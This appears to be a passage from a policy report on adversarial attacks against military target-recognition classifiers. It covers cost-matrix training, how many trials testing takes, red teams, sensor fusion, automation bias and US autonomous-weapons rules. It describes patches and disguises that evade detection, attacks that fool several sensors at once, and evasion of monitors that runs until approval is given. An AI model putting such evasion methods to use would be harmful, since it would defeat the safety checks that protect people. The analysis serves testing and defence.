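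They also compared 24 pairings of attack and defence. The attack that used calibrated probabilities to target costs did the most damage against every defence. The best defence against it was the expected-cost rule, also with calibrated probabilities. But against simpler attacks that pushed images towards random labels, calibration raised the defender's average cost from 2.94 to 3.21, so no single defence was best against every attack.

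Hartnett and colleagues did not test networks trained with a cost matrix. A valid certificate that such a network resists a particular error still holds when the attacker knows all the costs. But an attacker who knows the matrix can concentrate on the errors with low or zero cost, because the training did least to prevent them. If the matrix treats confusion between two hostile vehicles as harmless, the enemy could disguise a launcher as a less important hostile vehicle to move it down the target list.

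Keeping the matrix secret probably offers limited protection, since any opponent can guess that it assigns a high cost to missing a launcher. Hartnett and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could work out the rest of the matrix by observing the classifier's decisions. A cautious developer would give every plausible error at least a small cost and test the network against an attacker who knows the matrix.

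### Changing missions and neglected classes

The costs of errors change faster than developers can retrain a network. For a battery guarding a quiet border, the worst error may be a wrongful shot, but during a raid a few hours later it may be a miss. Engineers can give the expected-cost rule a new cost matrix at once. The certificates of Xin and colleagues are almost as flexible, since engineers can recalculate them without retraining. Protection built in by training takes much longer to change. It therefore makes sense to train against the errors that are costly in every mission and handle the rest by adjusting the decision threshold.

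Protecting one class can also weaken others. When Xin and colleagues gave more weight to one class in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the certified share of that class rose from 64.6 to 73.3 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 80.3 to 74.6 per cent, almost certainly because the model did worse on the other classes. Their own training method certified 81.1 per cent of the class, with an overall accuracy of 79.6 per cent.

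When targets are rare, even a small rise in false alarms can cancel the benefit of cost-sensitive training. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, where a miss cost 1 and a second look 0.05, checking every alarm under attack cost 13 and ignoring the classifier cost 10. Suppose cost-sensitive training raises detection under attack from 20 to 80 per cent but also raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 per cent. There are now only two misses but about 308 alarms to check, and the total cost rises to about 17, so the training makes matters worse even during an attack. Using the retrained classifier would cost less than ignoring it only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 1.5 per cent.

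A buyer should therefore ask how every class performs under attack. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) uses the error rate of the worst-protected class, which would expose a class that was left weak in training to protect others.

Searches found no published test of cost-sensitive robust training on military images. *ARMOR* trained its networks on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles, but gave every error the same weight. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) tested smoothing on the same data, including against an attack that adds physically plausible radar reflections. MSTAR would suit a trial of a cost matrix because its images already carry the vehicle labels that the matrix needs. But it contains almost no civilian traffic, so researchers would have to add some to measure how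 often a protected network labels a civilian lorry hostile.

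## Why testing cannot settle how a system will perform against an opponent

A buyer will want to test a classifier before relying on it, regardless of how its developers trained it. Trials can measure how often the system fails in conditions that the testers can reproduce. But showing that a failure is rare takes a very large number of trials, and no trial measures how the system performs in conditions that an opponent has kept hidden.

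### How many trials a low error rate takes

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share *p* of vehicles. If each vehicle is an independent trial, the chance of seeing *n* vehicles without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants a system with an error rate of *p* or worse to have only a small chance *α* of passing, so *n* must be large enough that

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

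$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Testers usually set *α* at 0.05, which they call 95 per cent confidence. They then need 2,995 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. For small error rates, the number of trials needed is close to 3/*p*. The bound for the 21 decal photographs came from the same formula, solved for *p*.

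Allowing a few errors makes the test longer:

| Error rate to rule out | No errors allowed | One error allowed | Two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The zero-error test is the shortest, but good systems often fail it. A classifier with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted 1 in 1,000, would get through 2,995 trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 58,000.

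In the earlier air-defence example, automatic firing at the 0.95 threshold required a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 21,000. To show this, testers would need about 63,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm. To show a miss rate below 5 per cent, they need only 59 hostile tracks, all detected. But if one track in 1,000 is hostile, collecting 59 would take about 59,000 tracks, so testers have to stage the hostile ones with aircraft playing the enemy.

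### Why video frames do not count as trials

A drone that films a lorry for one minute at 30 frames per second records 1,800 frames. If shade hides the lorry from the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that frames from the same episode are not additional independent trials.

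Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a test has *N* frames in clips of *m* frames each, and *r* is the correlation between errors on two frames from the same clip, the number of independent trials is roughly

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Suppose testers film 20 lorries for a minute each and the detector makes no mistakes. Treating the 36,000 frames as independent would suggest an error rate below about 1 in 12,000. But if *r*, the correlation between frames of the same lorry, is 0.5, the footage is equivalent to only about 40 independent trials, and the error rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

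Filming more lorries helps, but lorries filmed on the same afternoon with the same camera still share the light, the background and any fault in the lens. Testers who want independent evidence have to vary the day and the place as well.

Five settings each for height, camera angle, weather, season, background and vehicle type give 15,625 combinations of test conditions. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in each combination would take about 47 million trials. Testers can sample the combinations instead, but then they have to assume that performance changes gradually from one condition to the next. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input.

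### Poor results outside the test conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that worked well in ideal conditions. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it was then given data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program's own confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

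This is one officer's spoken account of one trial. It gives no sample size and does not separate misses from false alarms. But he describes an ordinary cause, and no opponent was involved. A commander who saw only the confidence scores would have had no warning of the failure.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are also old. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

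Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a book about Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the Pentagon's Maven algorithms had become good enough in deserts, but that their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. Early in the war in Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, tell intact ones from those with their turrets blown off, or recognise objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. Scores recovered after the Pentagon collected new satellite images and the suppliers retrained the models, but this took time.

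Manson also described a large effort, begun in 2023, to train models to detect Chinese vessels. The team recently showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But she had learned that accuracy was still disappointing despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the boats carrying the software have only one camera, and a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

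These figures do not show that analysts would do better without Maven. Manson said the team struggled to judge the algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84 per cent may apply only to one comparison. Software can also search far more territory than people. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

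Other published results measure different things, such as staffing. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven Smart System in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison does not show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

### What an opponent adds

An enemy that knows of a weakness can exploit it every time, as with the trucks under netting, but a test may miss it. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is parked in a way that always defeats the detector, for example half under a bridge. A test of 2,995 vehicles has a 5 per cent chance of including none parked that way, so the detector could pass with a perfect score. A longer test is likely to miss only rarer weaknesses, but one of those is enough for an enemy that can reproduce it.

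Lawfare, a US publication on national security, describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which eight Marines found weaknesses in a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, while others hid under a cardboard box.

A few trials can show that a classifier works against a disguise that testers already have. The classifier in the raid example had to detect at least 53 per cent of disguised tracks to be worth using. Five detections in five independent trials would show this with 95 per cent confidence, because a classifier with a detection rate of exactly 53 per cent would detect all five only about 4 per cent of the time. The result would apply only to that disguise, and an enemy who learned of the result would try another.

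Machine-learning researchers have repeatedly seen defences do well in tests and then fail against new attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences accepted at a leading conference, and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. Most of the defences had made useful gradients hard to calculate, so standard attacks failed and the defences scored well. When the three researchers replaced the difficult calculations with approximations, the attacks worked again. These were digital attacks on photographs, which are much easier to carry out than attacks on a battlefield, but the results are still a good reason to distrust a defence that has faced only attacks designed before it existed.

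RAND's retrained radar detector has not faced that second round, since nobody moved the corner reflectors to suit the new model.

### Countermeasures kept for wartime

An army with an effective disguise has good reason to save it for the first night of a war, when it is most useful. If the army paints the disguise on its launchers for a peacetime parade or exercise, foreign satellites will photograph it, and the other side can add the pictures to its training data.

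Electronic warfare offers a precedent. Armed forces hold back some radar frequencies, jamming techniques and procedures, which US forces call wartime reserve modes, so that an enemy first meets them in combat. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, an older rule on reprogramming electronic-warfare equipment as threats change, cites policy papers on reserve modes from 1987 and 1990. Under the rule, several agencies are expected to work together to reprogram equipment quickly and accurately, so the Air Force was already planning for equipment that would need new settings after encountering the enemy.

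Secrecy also disadvantages the side that hides the disguise, because it usually cannot test the pattern against the real classifier. RAND's Jeep trial showed how easily a pattern that works on a computer can fail outdoors. An army that prints and stores 500 roof sheets may find, on the first night it uses them, that they do not fool the classifier.

The opponent's uncertainty somewhat reassures the defender, but the tester still cannot tell whether the warehouse holds a pattern that works. More generally, Singh states that no finite test can rule out an adversary who behaves normally until the evaluator grants approval, then attacks.

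### Scarce equipment and secret data

Testers also have trouble reproducing the enemy they already know about. A car maker can photograph as many pedestrians as it likes, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missile launchers are hard to obtain, and most may come from satellites. Developers increasingly use synthetic images generated from real ones instead. A test on synthetic launchers measures whether the classifier recognises what the developer thinks a launcher looks like. If the developer is wrong about its shape or paint, the same mistake will appear in both the training and test images.

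Full-size replicas have a similar problem. Testers with two replica launchers can drive them past a drone 59 times, but they have still tested only two objects. If both replicas have a seam or a shade of green that the real launcher lacks, the detector may rely on it in all 59 passes.

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its March 2026 annual report, the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported that recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. Rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, detailed models of them. DOT&E wants test ranges to have enough movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with accurate radar reflections, coatings, camouflage and decoys.

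US forces also cannot carry out some tests on open ranges for security reasons, according to DOT&E, which proposes simulation instead. Simulation hides the test from foreign observers, but it includes only the countermeasures its programmers thought of.

Secrecy about results makes it hard for outsiders to check any of this. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published test set would help an enemy build a substitute model and practise on it. But secrecy also leaves Congress and the public dependent on leaks, interviews and the figures that officials choose to release.

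### A new model needs a new test

Maven recovered in Ukraine through retraining, and replacing a model regularly makes a stolen copy less useful to an attacker. But each retrained model is a different classifier, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it. A model retrained to recognise tanks in snow may become worse at recognising buses. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

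A developer who updates a model every month would need about 36,000 fresh trials a year to keep ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 under a single set of conditions. Running the old and new models on the same recordings takes less work, because analysts need to study only the cases where the two models' labels differ. This finds many accidental losses in accuracy, but the recordings predate the enemy's latest methods.

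Repeated testing can also let a poor model through by luck. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions in turn, each with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and each faces a fresh zero-error test of 2,995 trials. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

A buyer can correct for this by counting every attempt and lengthening the test. Keeping the overall risk at 5 per cent for up to 20 attempts would take about 6,000 trials per attempt, twice as many as for a single attempt. If the developer reuses the same test images, the correction is not enough, because each result helps to tune the next version to those images.

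Even an unchanged model needs periodic retesting, because the enemy buys new vehicles and the seasons change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that test evidence can become outdated without any declared update. They studied AI agents that use tools and keep a memory, which can change while in service, but their warning also applies to a classifier with fixed parameters because its surroundings change.

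### Approval with limits and an end date

Testing is still useful. A force that cannot prove a system safe against every opponent can still look hard for failures, state where its evidence applies, and stop using the system when the evidence no longer holds. Official US thinking has moved in this direction. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025) recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and certification for particular tasks. DOT&E's *Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024) aims for testing and monitoring throughout a system's operation.

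Adversarial testing usually means a red team, a group that plays the opponent and tries to make the system fail. The team should start after the developers have frozen the model, with access to its parameters and to paint, nets and cardboard boxes as well as optimised patterns. It should record how long each successful attack took and what it cost. If five people can defeat a detector in a weekend with materials from a hardware shop, so can an army. Six months of failed attempts by a well-funded team are encouraging, but the enemy may think of an attack that the team did not.

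A red team's failure to defeat a system supports only a limited claim about it, and approval should be equally limited. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave, though narrower claims may become possible as methods mature. For a classifier, a narrow claim might specify the vehicle types, heights and camera angles, terrain, disguises tested and model version.

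Software can enforce some of these limits. Runtime assurance adds a simpler, trusted program that monitors the system and switches to a safe fallback when the system leaves its approved range. In the Air Force trial, a program that compared the camera's angle with the angles in the training data would have flagged the near-vertical images at once, without any information about the neural network. It would not have detected a new paint scheme viewed from the usual angle.

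Finding new disguises requires monitoring actual results, but checking them at random is slow. In the disguised raid example, eight missed hostile tracks were among roughly 9,900 that raised no alarm, so a reviewer would need about 1,100 random checks, on average, to find the first missed track. Planting friendly vehicles for the detector to find is quicker and would expose a software fault or a dirty lens, but it would not reveal a new disguise because the planted vehicles would not have it.

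A more useful source of evidence is enemy equipment that a force finds by other means, such as a launcher that fires or one that ground troops capture. Analysts can check the recordings to see whether the detector reported it. Suppose a detector normally finds 95 per cent of launchers, and commanders decide in advance to suspend it if it misses three or more of ten launchers found in this way. Without an attack, it would miss that many in only about 1 per cent of sets of ten. If a disguise cut detection to 20 per cent, the third miss would come after about four launchers. These figures assume that misses are independent, and the method leaves out launchers that nobody finds.

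Somebody must then have the authority to act on the result. Richard and colleagues recommend defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty, so that the decision to field the system stays under review. Without these, a commander in mid-campaign has a strong incentive to explain away three misses and carry on.

Withdrawing approval also has drawbacks. Singh found that permanent revocation limits the harm an attacker can do but reduces the work the system completes. An enemy might reveal a disguise deliberately to get a good detector switched off. Commanders can lower that risk by withdrawing approval in stages, first sending every detection to an analyst and suspending the detector only if the misses continue. An air-defence battery under attack may not have time for the first stage, so its crew needs to have practised identifying tracks without the classifier.

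## How much sensor fusion and human review can absorb

A classifier's mistake does harm only if nothing else in the system corrects it. A radar may detect a launcher that a roof pattern hid from the camera, and an analyst may notice that a supposed launcher is a milk lorry. The more errors these checks catch, the less robust the classifier has to be. But designers can easily overestimate these checks, because whatever deceives the classifier may also deceive the other sensors or the analyst.

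### Two sensors and one disguise

Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sensor, such as cameras, radars and receivers that pick up an enemy's radio signals. Suppose that, against a certain disguise, a camera system misses 10 per cent of launchers and a radar system also misses 10 per cent. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{camera misses})\times P(\text{radar misses}\mid\text{camera misses})$$

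The last term is the radar's miss rate on the launchers that the camera missed. If the sensors fail independently, this rate is still 10 per cent, and the two sensors together miss 1 per cent of launchers. If the radar fails on exactly the same launchers as the camera, the rate is 100 per cent, and the two together miss 10 per cent, the same as the camera alone.

The formula also shows how robust the camera classifier must be. Suppose commanders will accept missing 5 per cent of disguised launchers, and an alarm from either sensor is enough to report a launcher.

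| Radar's miss rate among launchers the camera misses | Highest acceptable miss rate for the camera classifier |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

A classifier that misses half the disguised launchers would be good enough if the radar's misses were independent of the classifier's, but if the radar fails on the same vehicles, the classifier has to meet the whole requirement alone.

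Testers cannot tell which case applies by testing each sensor separately. They have to run both sensors on the same disguised launchers and check whether the radar detects the ones the camera missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the radar misses fewer than 10 per cent of these, they would need 29 launchers that the camera missed, and the radar would have to detect them all. If the camera misses one launcher in ten, they would have to test about 290 launchers to get those 29.

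Tests in bad weather are a poor substitute for tests against an adversary. Fog affects a camera much more than a radar, so their failures in fog may be close to independent. An enemy who knows about both sensors can try to defeat both at once, for instance by parking a missile launcher in a shed.

### Which errors the fusion rule removes

In the earlier drone example, ten of 10,000 vehicles carried launchers, and the camera system found nine and mislabelled 1 per cent of the other vehicles. The table shows the effect of adding a radar and a signals receiver with the same error rates, assuming that all errors are independent. The last column gives the result if a pattern makes the camera system miss every launcher.

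| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers missed | False alarms | Launchers missed if the camera fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 | 100 | 10 |
| Camera or radar | 0.1 | 199 | 1.0 |
| Camera and radar | 1.9 | 1 | 10 |
| Any two of the three | 0.3 | 3 | 1.9 |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but it almost doubles misses and lets an enemy hide by defeating only one sensor. Accepting an alarm from either sensor has the opposite effect. The enemy must defeat both to hide, but a decoy that fools either one causes a false alarm. A force could sensibly accept any alarm when searching and require agreement before firing.

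The two-out-of-three rule looks best in the table, but a launcher crew can defeat the signals receiver by switching off its radios. If a roof pattern also defeats the camera, only the radar can detect the launchers, and the system misses all ten because the rule requires detections from two sensors.

Designers can also send disagreements between sensors to an analyst. In the example, the camera and radar disagree about roughly 200 vehicles, of which about two carry launchers. When the pattern defeats the camera, the disagreements include nine of the ten launchers, so an analyst who checks them all has a good chance of finding most launchers. But the total rises only to about 207, too small an increase for anyone to recognise as a sign of attack. The analysts in the earlier example also had time for only 120 alarms.

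### What is known about fused sensors under attack

Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend fusion because a printed patch that fools a camera would not fool a radar or a signals receiver. An enemy without access to the defender's network would have to deceive all three kinds of sensor at once. The argument is sound for a printed patch, but the researchers did not test it by attacking a fused system, and instead studied an accident that involved no attack.

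On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle. The vehicle had cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to Zhang and colleagues' reading of the official investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

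Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping one continuous record of each object, even when the classifier changes its label. Uber later made such a change, and the investigators reported that the new software would have prevented the collision. A military tracker with the same feature could keep following a disguised launcher even if its label kept switching between "lorry" and "bus".

Researchers have since built objects that deceive several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed objects to evade every camera-LiDAR detector they tested. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) cites later work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together. Ordinary printed patterns don't fool infrared cameras, but *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a patch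 that misleads both infrared and visible-light cameras by exploiting differences in how colours absorb infrared.

There is less evidence that an attacker can create a false object on two sensors at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes using an infrared laser against the camera and false laser returns against the LiDAR, timed so that the two sensors agree. The researchers fed the fusion software the outputs such an attack would produce and left the physical equipment for later work.

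The LiDAR experiments all concern road vehicles, whose sensors are mounted on one car and work at short range. Fooling a drone's camera and a distant aircraft's radar together may be much harder. But Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensors and found that only a few targeted fusion, so successful attacks on fusion are rare partly because researchers have seldom attempted them.

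A fused system can also rely so heavily on one sensor that the other is little help. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacked one sensor at a time in five fusion models. The strongest ordinary blur on the front camera's images reduced the mean average precision of the two object detectors from 0.363 to 0.272 and from 0.473 to 0.353. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points reduced scores only slightly, from 0.380 to 0.370 and from 0.575 to 0.559.

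The second result partly reflects how little the detectors used the radar, rather than robustness. Zhou and colleagues explain that such models commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. In that design, the radar can correct a launcher's estimated position but cannot reveal a launcher the camera missed. The attacks were blurs and lens distortions, not optimised patterns, so the figures can't be used to predict the effect of a roof patch. A buyer could check for the same weakness by blanking out the camera and counting what the system still detects.

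### Repeated looks at the same vehicle

Even a single camera gets many chances to detect a vehicle. If a patch works in a share *q* of frames and the camera records *f* frames per second, the average wait for a detection is

$$\frac{1}{(1-q)\,f}=\frac{1}{0.01\times30}\approx3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

for a patch that works in 99 per cent of frames at 30 frames per second. This is the RAND estimate mentioned earlier. If frames are independent, as the estimate assumes, the chance of crossing ten seconds of video unseen is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent, and the chance of lasting a minute is about one in 70 million.

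If the patch instead succeeds or fails for a whole second at a time, the average wait before detection rises to about 100 seconds, and the vehicle has a 55 per cent chance of staying hidden for a minute.

The result also depends on how many detections the software requires before it reports a vehicle. If one frame is enough, and the detector mislabels an ordinary lorry in one frame out of 1,000, each lorry causes a false alarm about every 33 seconds. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three detections in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the software would take over nine hours on average to find the patched launcher. If the patch instead fails for a full second at a time, the same rule finds the launcher in about 100 seconds. RAND suggests software that links separate detections into a track. The designers of that software would need to measure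 how long a patch's failures last before choosing how many detections in a row to require.

### How people respond to the software's advice

A human reviewer who approves or rejects alarms works like the second sensor in a rule that requires both sensors to agree. The reviewer can remove false alarms but may also reject real ones. Human approval before a strike does not protect against a pattern that hides a target.

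Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, partly determines how many false alarms a reviewer removes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

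When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and cover only the easier images, which showed everything needed for a correct answer. The cadets scored 77 per cent in practice rounds. The public scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to trust their own judgement. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

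The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total for easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent). Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in ordinary conditions, but when an enemy first uses a new disguise, the classifier will still have its good test record, and reviewers may trust it when they should not.

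*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger effects. In the first experiment, 135 people briefly saw eight pictures in succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

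When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. They could look at the picture for as long as they liked, but extra time is of little use to reviewers when the picture no longer contains the information they need. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend the task to model real targeting procedures, so the 58.3 per cent is not an estimate of how often trained analysts would reverse their identifications.

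Other research suggests that professionals may show less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker bias than the rest of the nine.

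Expert screeners may gain little from detection software. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave 30 certified screeners and 31 students up to 20 seconds to look for a gun or knife in each X-ray. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners', although the screeners followed its advice more often than the students did. The aid always raised an alarm when a bag contained a weapon, so the experiment could not show whether screeners would overlook a weapon the software had missed.

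### Separate evidence, time and attention

The formula for two sensors applies to reviewers too. How much a reviewer helps depends on how often they accept an alarm when the classifier is wrong, and that depends on what they can check. An analyst who sees only a label and a score has little basis for disagreeing, and checking the target against the database that produced the error adds no evidence. An analyst who watches the original video may recognise a printed sheet that the model labelled a launcher, and one who can send a second drone will also catch some convincing dummies.

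Airport screeners have unusually good evidence besides the X-ray image. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how they decide within seconds whether a bag looks suspicious, and how suspicious bags then go for a chemical trace test or a hand search. A pattern that causes the X-ray software to misclassify a bag does not change what a searcher finds inside it.

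Military reviewers may have much less time than people searching bags. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes retired General Michael Kurilla as saying that US Central Command had built a system that could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. At 1,000 targets a day, 20 analysts on duty at all times and sharing the work equally could give each target about 29 minutes of one person's attention. A single commander making every decision would have about 86 seconds per target. Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate that humans make the decisions, which leaves open how long they have and what evidence they see.

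Attention may also decline when most alarms are false. We found no experiment that measured this among people who review military targets. The closest evidence comes from airport security. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that real weapons are so rare in bags that screeners become more willing to call a bag harmless and miss more threats. To counter this, many airports project recorded images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags and tell screeners whether they spotted them.

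A military unit could similarly insert recordings of known launchers into an analyst's queue. This might keep analysts alert and would measure how many real targets they wrongly reject. It would not prepare them for a disguise that nobody has recorded.

### When there is no second look

Missile defence crews often have neither separate evidence nor enough time for review. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to approve or refuse the shot, and almost no other information they could use to correct the software.

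In the earlier air-defence example, where a wrongful shot was judged 20 times as bad as a miss, automatic firing was justified only if the system mislabelled no more than one harmless track in 21,000. If a crew rejected 90 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real threats, the limit would relax to one in 2,100. If the crew could reject only 10 per cent of the false alarms, the limit would be about one in 19,000, and the classifier would have to be almost as accurate as it would without a crew, even under attack.

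Better evidence does not help a crew that has no chance to take it in. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a system's correct output.

Much of the useful human review in missile defence therefore has to happen before a missile appears. Commanders can match the firing criteria to the weapons the enemy has, as the British board recommended after the loss of the Tornado. They can also connect batteries to other radars and restrict automatic firing to areas without friendly or civilian aircraft.

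## What official requirements ask for

Governments have written some of these precautions into rules. Several of the rules mention deliberate deception, but none of the main ones states how often a classifier may fail when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must also design any AI in the weapon to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing (false signals that imitate real ones).

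The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside software errors and human mistakes, so a developer cannot excuse a classifier's error by saying the enemy caused it.

The directive sets no error rate. It requires the standard of testing to match the potential consequences of an unintended attack, which applies the idea behind a cost matrix without giving figures. One senior official must oversee research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and must write "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI parts, that official and the Pentagon's AI office must turn the department's ethical principles into testable requirements. Reliability is one of those principles, so the requirements could include error rates, but the directive does not require them to.

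Official requirements focus more on unintended attacks than on missed targets. They define minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and add that this does not mean never firing. The definition covers missed targets only indirectly, through its reference to the mission, so a buyer who wants a limit on them under adversarial attack has to add one.

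Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. At the second review, they check that the tests included possible enemy actions and that developers have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly. The weapon needs a new review if expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those expected when it was approved. This is a sensible trigger for retesting, but it works only if somebody learns of the new countermeasure.

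Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment. A battery like the Patriots of 2003 would probably be exempt too, but would still have to meet the general rules on design and testing. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Read literally, it may leave out a detector that searches an unarmed drone's video for launchers, even if its labels are later used to aim missiles.

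Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because commanders choose to keep an operator in control. A change of policy could make such a weapon count as autonomous without any change to its classifier.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate sections on testing and legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked the Pentagon to limit the use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. They also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

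### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September. News searches found no report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be robust, and defines robustness as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including outside the intended conditions. The definition doesn't specify the level of performance or mention an adversary. The memorandum mentions adversarial attacks only in its definition of incident response, which concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. It also ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, either of which could set a performance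 level and account for adversaries.

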